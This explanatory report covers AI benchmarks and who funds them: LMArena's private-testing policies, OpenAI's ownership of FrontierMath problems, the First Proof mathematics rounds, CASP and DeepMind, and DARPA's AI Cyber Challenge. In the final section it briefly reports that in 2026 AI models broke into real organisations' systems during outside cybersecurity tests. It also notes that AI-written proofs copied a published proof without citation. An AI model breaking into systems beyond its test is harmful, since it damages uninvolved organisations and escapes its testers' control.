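The Arena is partly to blame, because it listed the experimental version even though its policy had limited the leaderboard to publicly available models for more than a year. ARC Prize had a similar problem when the o3 model that OpenAI released turned out to be different from the one it had tested. In both cases, the score may have been accurate for the tested system but of little help to customers in judging the one they could use.

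### The rules since 2025

The Arena kept private testing but changed the rules for it. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated for the first time that developers could test several variants before release. It also introduced a public list of retired models.

In September, LMArena (2025) began marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from before the model's release, until enough fresh votes had arrived. The policy covers more models than the change LMArena had proposed in its reply, which would have applied only when more than 10 models were in testing at once. However, the policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed, while the proposal required 2,000.

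Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, contains the clearest response to the Llama 4 episode. A developer may now have a score published shortly before a model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical and release the model within two weeks. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

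The April policy still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, so a ranked model could behave differently from the one that customers get by default. A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits this option. It also restricts the leaderboard to developers' own foundation models, so a company like Sakana could not enter the kind of system it used at AtCoder, which was built on other companies' models.

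Sampling has become more even, at least according to the written policies. In September 2025, a higher score still increased a public model's chance of appearing in a battle. The 2026 policies describe the chances as "typically uniform", with exceptions.

The study's two proposals on private testing were that Arena permanently publish every private score and set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. A developer can still test 27 variants and withdraw 26 without the public seeing their scores, whereas ARC Prize must publish a pre-release score once the model comes out. Buyers should therefore discount a good Arena score somewhat, especially while it is preliminary.

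### A company paid by the developers it ranks

In 2024 the Arena relied on donated money, cloud computing and model credits, which LMSYS said came with no strings attached. It became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported a further round at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

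The company's income now comes from AI developers and other businesses. It launched a paid testing service in September 2025, and LMArena (2026) put its run rate at more than $30 million that December. By June 2026, the run rate had passed $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall faster than subscription revenue would.

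The company has promised that its leaderboard will never favour or disfavour any developer, and there is no public evidence that a customer has bought a better rank. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules, because the paid service builds on large developers' frequent private testing. A strict limit on variants, or a requirement to publish bad scores, could drive away the customers who spend most. Arena does not specify in its published policies which pre-release tests are free and which are part of the paid service.

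### Who still tests before release

Private models carry codenames, so outsiders usually learn of a test only afterwards. OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit", and Google DeepMind tested an image model as "Nano Banana", according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) shows that GPT-5 was added to three leaderboards on August 7, 2025, the day of its release. This was possible because users had already voted on the model during testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was added on August 11, six days after its release, which suggests that Anthropic had not tested it there beforehand, or at least not for long.

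Private testing before release evidently continued on a large scale. In January 2026 LMArena counted more than 400 new model evaluations since May 2025 and remarked on the number of codenames. That month it also named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that used its evaluations to improve their models. It did not name Anthropic or Meta, but it was only giving examples. The Next Web reported in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all routinely cited Arena ranks when they launched models. These reports don't show which developers are testing privately in late 2026, and Arena doesn't publish a list of them.

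### What developers get besides a rank

A rank on launch day is useful publicity, but a private test is valuable even if the public never hears of it. The developer can learn which of its candidate models people prefer before it commits to releasing one. The judges are members of the public who ask their own questions and don't know whose model they are judging.

Developers also get data. Under the 2024 policy, a developer with an unreleased model received the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. Under the policies since September 2025, Arena shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models, with no stated limit on the proportion shared. According to LMArena's *New Product*, paying customers also get detailed analysis, representative samples of user feedback and guaranteed delivery dates.

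Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that supply developers with human judgements for training models. If that is right, developers pay Arena partly for material that helps them build their next models, and they would have a reason to pay even if Arena stopped publishing rankings.

Few developers could easily collect data like Arena's elsewhere. *$100M in eight months*, by Angelopoulos, reports totals of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. A developer's own chatbot may have far more users, but they don't normally compare its answers with a rival's. Arena's users make these comparisons unpaid, in return for free access to the newest models, sometimes before release.

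However, the votes reflect the preferences of a particular group of users. Singh and colleagues noted that Arena users leaned towards software developers and that the site cut off prompts at 12,000 characters. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer. A company that earns most of its money from long programming or office tasks learns only part of what it needs from short chats. Arena added an Agent Mode in 2026 to test models on longer tasks, and Angelopoulos reported more than 5 million turns a month soon after the launch. That data should be closer to the work business customers pay for.

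## Research mathematics: FrontierMath and First Proof

OpenAI paid for and owns the core set of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. This is a closer tie than developers have to Arena, which earns its money from those it ranks. First Proof started without funding in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research.

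### What OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in a fourth. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. Models may write and run Python code, and they earn a point only for a correct final answer, so a computer can grade the answers. Only 12 of the problems are public, according to Our World in Data.

Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

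- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 held-out problems, for which it receives only the statements.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores.
- Epoch AI may not share the problems or solutions with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

Developers therefore had unequal access. Google or Anthropic could learn how its model scored, but could not study the problems unless OpenAI agreed. The right to publish any score still protects them, because OpenAI cannot suppress a result that beats its own.

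The held-out set was a limited safeguard, because a company that has the problem statements can hire mathematicians to solve them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Epoch AI was also still finalising the set in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced its first FrontierMath score.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's involvement was confidential at first. Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose it and asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a funder without explaining that the company owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

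The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many didn't know. According to a contractor's account, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most contributors had the impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. A mathematician might reasonably agree to write a problem for an independent test but refuse to write one for OpenAI.

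Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open with contributors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they began work, and to disclose both to the public. It kept OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI had already commissioned it to add even harder problems.

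### Two scores for o3

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power. OpenAI's result may also have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The model had probably changed as well, because OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the version tested in December.

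Any of these could explain much of the gap even if OpenAI didn't cheat. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model's score of 10% would be surprisingly low.

The contractor's account repeats a second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means checking a model's performance during development. Even with a ban on training, this would give the company a smaller advantage by letting it keep whichever version scored best, as developers can with private variants on the Arena. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and outsiders cannot check it.

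### Corrected problems and a nearly perfect score

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That many errors can distort scores considerably, because automatic grading rejects a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Keeping the problems secret probably made the errors harder to find, since few outside mathematicians could check them.

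The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems. The two sets differ, but corrections to a minority of the problems could explain only part of the rise.

OpenAI's access is also unlikely to explain Astra's score as a whole. The January 2025 statement did not say how much of the harder set OpenAI would see. But a score of 97.6% means Astra failed only about one problem, so if Epoch AI had withheld ten of the 43 solutions, Astra must have solved at least nine of those ten. Access is a bigger worry when a model solves only a quarter of the problems, since its developer could have seen the solutions to all of them.

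A newer test avoids leaked solutions by using conjectures that nobody had resolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another with a counterexample. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

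Astra also ran with a larger budget than intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. Its unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but the researchers excluded that result from its score because it exceeded the spending limit.

### Ten problems with sealed answers

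Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues created First Proof to test AI on proofs, which FrontierMath's automatic marking cannot assess. Each problem had come up in one of their own projects, and they had solved it in roughly five pages or less without publishing the answer. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. In *First Proof* (2026), they write that none of them worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

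One of the ten problems is about networks of points joined by lines. Each point is assigned a number, and each line's value is the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A group of points is "ε-light" if, whatever numbers are assigned, the values of the lines inside the group add up to at most ε times the total for all lines. The problem is to determine whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network of n points contains an ε-light group of at least cεn points.

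If every point is joined to every other, a group of two or more points is ε-light only if it has at most εn members. The strongest possible guarantee is therefore proportional to εn. A model could guess the answer to this yes-or-no question, so an expert has to read the proof.

The mathematicians posted encrypted answers and revealed them on February 13, about a week after releasing the problems. They had tried many of the problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think beforehand. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct.

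These trials also posed a small risk to secrecy. The team had turned off the option to share data for training, but noted that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. The answers had never been online.

### What OpenAI and Google submitted

At the start of February 14, California time, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems by an internal model it was still training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said six were likely to be correct, but the company withdrew one of these, Problem 2, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI still thought at least five had a high chance of being correct, including the one on ε-light groups.

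OpenAI was fairly open about how its staff had helped the model. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Pachocki called the project a "side-sprint" and admitted that its method left much to be desired.

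Google's team said its approach involved "absolutely no human intervention", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. By the magazine's count, Google and OpenAI together had at least partially solved eight problems, compared with three for the public. But the organisers did not supervise either company, so the gap could come from better unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

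The organisers did not grade the February submissions, so there was no official count of accepted proofs. In *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. The magazine's count of eight includes partial solutions, so the two figures may be consistent. Some proofs were so hard to follow that mathematicians could barely check them.

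First Proof offered new problems with sealed answers, but no prize or ranking. OpenAI used them to test a model in training. James Lee, one of its researchers, said that the company was training the model to reason more rigorously and that First Proof "seemed like the perfect testbed". The model solved two problems early on and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as its training continued.

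### The organisers take over the testing

The second round, in June 2026, removed most of the uncertainty about human help. The organisers set up a nonprofit foundation, ran every system themselves and gave each one 24 hours with no further human input. They accepted only models the public could use, or harnesses based on them, and published the code, logs and costs. A third round in October kept this basic design.

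| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Unreleased models | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Grading | Online discussion | Two or three referees per proof | Two or three referees per proof |
| Frontier developers that submitted systems | OpenAI, Google | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |

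Secrecy was also tighter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary tests in which problem authors tried their problems only on models whose providers kept no data. They also had to write, in advance, what was new in their proofs and how hard they thought the problems were. This made it harder to call a problem easy just because an AI had solved it.

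Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs, which the organisers had labelled with animal names to hide which system had written them. The referees sorted the proofs into four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejected. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with a mathematical gap could get "minor revisions" only if the referee was confident that another expert could fix it without a further check.

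For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. The most successful system was ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, but it cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Results that First Proof (2026) published in October imply that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June and OpenAI's model solved five.

The grading also revealed weaknesses that a count of correct answers would not show. The AI proofs often treated routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one. Three systems solved Richard Schwartz's problem about Möbius bands by adapting his published proof of a similar result. Several solutions copied his phrasing and labels without citing him, which the organisers said they would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission. But on another problem, one system found a correct proof that differed from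 the authors' own and impressed the referees.

The ban on unreleased models kept some of the strongest systems out. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that Google's mathematics system Aletheia and Anthropic's full Claude Mythos were absent, and attributes this to the difficulty of ruling out human help. A simpler explanation, at least for Mythos, is that models had to be available to the public. Moskowitz reports that the organisers turned down offers to test internal models, so some companies evidently wanted a test on their own terms.

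### Anthropic joins in October

Five systems took part in the October round. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic submitted Siege, a set of published instructions that guides Claude Opus 5.5 through a proof. Outside teams built the other three. The table lists the systems named in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), with scores and search settings from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

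| System | Main models | Web search | Correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Off | 0 |

The organisers changed the scoring to discourage bad proofs, which take experts a long time to read. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof with an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Blank answers and answers that openly claimed only partial progress scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

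Suppose a system estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and will otherwise score −1. Its expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it does better to submit nothing. But the most widely quoted figure was the number of correct answers, which a blank can never raise. Siege left five problems blank, so it could have got at most five right. It got three of the five it submitted, which makes Anthropic's result look less poor than three out of ten.

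The table doesn't compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under equal conditions either. Astra had web search and ran at maximum reasoning effort, while Siege had no search and ran Opus 5.5 at "high" effort. Harnesses also made a large difference. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used Astra, but one solved two more problems than Astra alone and the other solved three fewer.

Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Both systems solved two more problems than their June versions, which First Proof presents as an improvement. An improvement is plausible, but the problems and the scoring had changed, and ten problems are too few to measure a gain of two reliably. A system with a 70% chance of solving each problem would solve between five and nine of them about 92% of the time.

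### Money, labour and independence

FrontierMath is much better at measuring small differences. On 300 problems, the same 70% system would usually score within about five percentage points of its true level. Epoch AI can also test each new model on the same problems and mark the answers by computer. OpenAI's funding made a set of this size possible, though Epoch AI says it had approached several potential funders first.

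First Proof has to find ten new problems for every round, because it publishes the old ones. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable problems a year, according to Abouzaid and colleagues. Each round also takes two days of work from about 30 referees. The computing is trivial by comparison, at least for OpenAI's entries. Publishing the problems, proofs and referee reports lets anyone check them for mistakes, which is impossible for most of FrontierMath.

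The February round was the only one without money from AI companies. For the second, First Proof requested donations from companies whose systems it was considering testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic donated. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helped fund the third, as did DARPA and several foundations. Some of this money goes to the referees as modest research grants, so developers are helping to pay the people who grade their models.

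The donations create a conflict of interest, but a milder one than FrontierMath's. They come without conditions, and the organisers do not use them to pay the editorial board. Referees don't know whose proof they are reading. Most importantly, donors don't own the problems or see the solutions before the test. ARC Prize also denies its sponsors access to hidden tasks. Epoch AI could have taken OpenAI's money on similar terms only if OpenAI had been willing to pay for problems it would not own.

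Open entry in February showed what companies could do with unreleased models, which the later rounds could not show, but it was poor evidence of how well those models worked alone. The stricter rules produced results that could be compared across systems available to mathematicians. Entering also took developers little effort, since the organisers did the testing.

OpenAI asked in February for a more rigorous test. It then entered both later rounds under the organisers' rules and publicly lost to an academic harness in each. Google has been less involved since February. It has helped fund First Proof, and ProofCouncil used one of its models in October, but Google entered no system of its own in either later round. The next round is due in the first half of January 2027.

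## CASP: a developer that won and stopped entering

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested predictions of protein structures every two years since 1994. Like First Proof, it uses problems whose answers have not yet been published. DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) came first in 2018 and 2020, then stopped entering. Most of the leading groups in later contests built on its models, and in 2025 the company gave CASP money when public funding ran short.

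### A test with unpublished answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and it depends on that shape to do its job. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. CASP tests how well computers can predict it from the sequence of amino acids alone. CASP (2026) describes the procedure for its latest round, CASP17:

1. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure offer it as a target and keep their data confidential.
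2. CASP publishes the sequences between late April and the end of July. Research groups send in up to five predicted structures, called models, for each target and mark one as their first choice.
3. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest that they judge.
4. CASP publishes all the predictions and scores shortly before a conference at the end of the year.

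Using new targets limits contamination, and a group cannot hide a poor prediction after submitting it. The drawback is that CASP depends on laboratories to supply the targets. It obtained about 1,300 over its first sixteen rounds.

Entrants must also submit an abstract describing their method, and CASP publishes these abstracts. A group that doesn't submit one gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. CASP's description of the round doesn't mention a requirement to release code, so CASP requires much less disclosure than ARC Prize's competition does.

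The best-known accuracy measure is the Global Distance Test total score, or GDT_TS. As UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains, it is based on the percentage of a protein's α-carbons (one carbon atom in each amino acid) that lie within a set distance of their positions in the experimental structure. The score averages the percentages for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre:

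GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a model places 50% of these atoms within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 77.5. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

### The wins of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a deep neural network to estimate the distance between each pair of amino acids, then adjusted a structure step by step to fit those estimates. Earlier methods had mostly predicted only which pairs were in contact. The hardest targets in 2018 were 43 protein sections with no known similar structure to use as a template. DeepMind later reported that AlphaFold had produced high-accuracy models for 24 of them, compared with 14 for the next-best method. "High accuracy" was a looser standard than experimental accuracy, which very few models of proteins without templates reached.

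The win still unsettled academics. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard, described a "broad sense of existential angst" among researchers, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. He and his colleagues worried that the best research would move into companies and leave academics with "mere breadcrumbs". In the short term, academic groups caught up, reproducing the first AlphaFold's performance.

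AlphaFold 2 won by far more in 2020. DeepMind reported a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all targets. AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. DeepMind calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check them because CASP publishes the predictions. The Decoder's *CASP15* counts 70 accurate structures among nearly 100 targets, which is close to the organisers' judgement that predictions rivalled experiment for about two-thirds of single proteins. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said that "in some sense, the problem is solved", according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*.

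### CASP without DeepMind

DeepMind did not enter in 2022. It had released AlphaFold 2's code the year before, so other groups could run the model, change its input and enter the results. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), no group stood out, and most of the best-scoring ones used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many of the top groups focused on the model's input, collecting more sequences of related proteins, which contain clues about which parts of a protein touch, and trying several versions of that collection on hard targets.

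The largest advance in 2022 was in predicting complexes, several molecules bound together. CASP attributes it mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. DeepMind's work thus kept improving the results even though the company did not enter.

AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, as the next round was starting. It could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules such as DNA, RNA and potential drugs. This time DeepMind published a paper and opened a web server but held back the code. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed an open letter of protest, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024). After the first 500 or so had signed, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They released it in November, too late for that year's contestants. Google DeepMind still grants access to the trained parameters at its "sole discretion", and its server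 is for non-commercial use only.

The group list for 2024 includes an entry called "AF3-server", but the Swedish researcher Arne Elofsson submitted it, and DeepMind does not appear to have entered. His conference talk, *30 years of attempts of manual predictions in CASP*, shows how awkward the server's restrictions were. He used three Google accounts, which together allowed 60 jobs a day, and generated 13,230 models. He had to split proteins too large for the server and join the parts afterwards. When the server didn't offer the small molecule he needed, he ran a similar one and swapped in the right one by hand.

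*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 performed about as well as the top groups and, for complexes, slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2. That is a good result for a public server, though far from DeepMind's lead in 2020. DeepMind's own team might have got better results from the model, since it would not have faced the server's limits on the number of jobs, input size and types of molecules.

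Most of the other groups working on complexes in 2024 also relied on AlphaFold 3 or AlphaFold-Multimer, DeepMind's earlier version for complexes. Yet *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the target complexes as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Targets in which an antibody binds to another molecule were especially hard.

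DeepMind probably did not enter in 2026 either, though the public evidence is incomplete. CASP's list of prediction servers, which submit models automatically, includes none under the name of DeepMind or of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, set up to build on AlphaFold. But the list leaves out expert groups, which made up 195 of the 269 groups registered at CASP's mid-season count. Better evidence is a July 2026 Financial Times report that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. A spokesperson told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many of the staff moves had happened more than a year earlier, so there may have been nobody left whose job was to prepare an entry.

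CASP received more than 53,000 models in 2022 and more than 120,000 in 2024, after its most famous winner had stopped entering. In 2026 a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin reported several first places, including in single proteins and immune complexes, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. The team's software runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of the resulting structures. Xinhua, which got its information from the supercomputer center, did not say whether any of the engines was AlphaFold.

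### Why DeepMind may have stopped

DeepMind does not appear to have publicly explained its absence from CASP. Its statements about AlphaFold concern access to the model and the end of the team, so using them to explain its absence is partly inference.

Moult explained the break-up of DeepMind's AlphaFold team by saying that the company had finished what it set out to do. He told Randolph that DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could test its success cleanly, and "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". From DeepMind's perspective, he said, "they did it. What's the next mission?" His reasoning fits the company's decision to stop entering CASP at least as well. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind vice-president, has said that for nine years the company's strategy was to focus on grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning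 AlphaFold team* quotes him as adding that "the strategy has evolved", and reports that some of the staff moved to work on Gemini.

Later results support this for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues (2025), the contest's organisers, found no significant overall improvement in single-protein prediction in 2024, probably because most predictions already agreed with experiment about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. But DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3, which predict the structures of complexes. CASP tested predictions of complexes in 2022 and 2024, and DeepMind could have entered either model. A solved problem therefore explains why DeepMind had no reason to repeat its 2020 entry, but not why it stayed out of categories it was still working on.

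Concern about publicity could explain DeepMind's absences, although nobody at the company has said so. After 2020, people would have expected it to win again, and a narrow defeat would have been news. By 2022 it would also have been competing against groups that had spent the season improving on its own model. The Nobel Prize that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared for AlphaFold 2 cannot have influenced the first two absences, because it was announced in October 2024, after that year's prediction season had ended. The prize left the company with even less to gain from entering in 2026.

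It has meanwhile become harder for AlphaFold to do well at CASP. The organisers now look for targets on which current methods fail. In their call for targets, they tell laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. A company entering AlphaFold 3 in 2026 would have faced problems chosen partly because AlphaFold 3 struggles with them.

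The commercial explanation has the clearest statement supporting it, though the statement was about access to AlphaFold 3, not about entering CASP. Kohli told Nature that DeepMind had to balance making the model accessible to scientists against Alphabet's wish to "pursue commercial drug discovery" through Isomorphic. In 2026, CASP emphasised categories including antibodies and the binding of small molecules to proteins, where a better method could be very valuable to a drug company. Academics had also reproduced the first AlphaFold quickly after its win, so DeepMind knew how soon competitors could use a published advance.

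Secrecy is a weak explanation for DeepMind's absence in 2022. DeepMind had just given away AlphaFold 2's code and was publishing a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. Even in 2024, a CASP abstract would not have had to reveal more than the AlphaFold 3 paper did. Secrecy would be a better reason to keep a later, unpublished Isomorphic model out of the contest, since even a short description might help a rival.

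The company seems to have stayed out the first time mostly because it had met its goal and had little publicity left to gain. Commercial secrecy probably mattered more from 2024 on, and by 2026 the end of the team may have been reason enough.

Drug companies help fund OpenFold to avoid depending on Google. AlQuraishi co-founded the project in 2021 to reproduce AlphaFold's advances openly. Funders get early access to its models and a say in its research priorities, but OpenFold also releases the models, code and training data to everyone. Such projects make CASP less dependent on what DeepMind chooses to release.

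### Who pays for CASP

CASP's main public funder has been the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), through its institute for general medical sciences. A copy of the grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists a $638,990 award for 2024 and an end date of May 31, 2025. The 2024 award was less than twice the retail price of the twelve runs in which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra.

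CASP was short of money before the grant ended. In September 2024 the organisers warned that an "extremely tight funding situation" would probably prevent them from paying for outstanding predictors to attend the conference. On July 19, 2025, seven weeks after the end date in the grant record, they announced in CASP's *Message Board* (2025) that the contest had run into funding difficulties and that Google DeepMind had made a "one-time unrestricted gift" to help until CASP secured longer-term funding. The notice doesn't give the amount or mention any other AI developer.

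CASP's website still listed the NIH institute as its sponsor in late 2026, but that alone doesn't show that a new grant had replaced the old one. The 2026 round went ahead, with a conference in Rome.

The gift creates less of a conflict of interest than OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems, because DeepMind apparently had no entry of its own to favour and CASP describes the money as unrestricted. DeepMind also had a tie to the contest through Jumper, who sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. The 2026 page lists him under Google DeepMind, although he announced that June that he was leaving for Anthropic. The board also includes several academics, and independent assessors judge the predictions.

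DeepMind had good reason to be grateful to CASP, which had tested AlphaFold publicly in a way no in-house benchmark could have matched. It also still had some interest in the contest's survival, since CASP measures what other people can do with DeepMind's models. But neither reason obliges the company to pay again, and a single gift is a poor substitute for a grant that had run since 2012.

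## Cybersecurity challenges and the 2026 halts in outside testing

Google DeepMind had competed in CASP before it gave money to the contest. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models from the start but never competed. Universities and security firms built the entries. A year after the final, developers and testing firms halted some outside cybersecurity tests because models had broken into real organisations' systems.

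### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. DARPA ran the contest with the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H. ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to bringing the systems into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

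The targets were real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, most of them written by hand to avoid contamination. The altered code stayed out of the programs' public versions, according to DARPA (2025).

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Seven of the 42 teams advanced to the final, which had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the scored round, in which the systems ran for about 143 hours while their makers had no access to them. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they also had the organisers' data and the other finalists' code.

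Teams earned points for four things:

- An input that proved a flaw by making the program misbehave earned 1 to 2 points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct judgement on whether an automated security alert was genuine earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- Correctly linking the findings about one flaw earned up to 7 points, and a wrong link could cost as much.

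The first three awards shrank steadily to half their full value at the deadline. A team that proved and patched a flaw immediately earned eight points before any bonus for linking, while a team that did so at the last minute earned four. Inaccuracy also lowered a team's score on a task, by about 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%.

### Results of the final

DARPA announced the results in August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

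| Team | Points | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | None |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | None |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | None |

The accuracy rule lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by only 0.6. Without it, Theori would have come second and won another $1.5 million. Prizes over the whole contest came to more than $29 million. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that built their systems into software used in critical infrastructure.

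DARPA originally said that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws. It later corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raises the share found from 77% to 86%. The systems patched 43 of the flaws, or 68%. In the semifinal, they had found 37% and patched 25%. These figures combine the results of all the teams, so a single system would probably find and patch fewer flaws.

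The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the systems look somewhat cheaper than they are, because companies pay bounties only when someone finds a flaw, while a task cost money even if it produced nothing.

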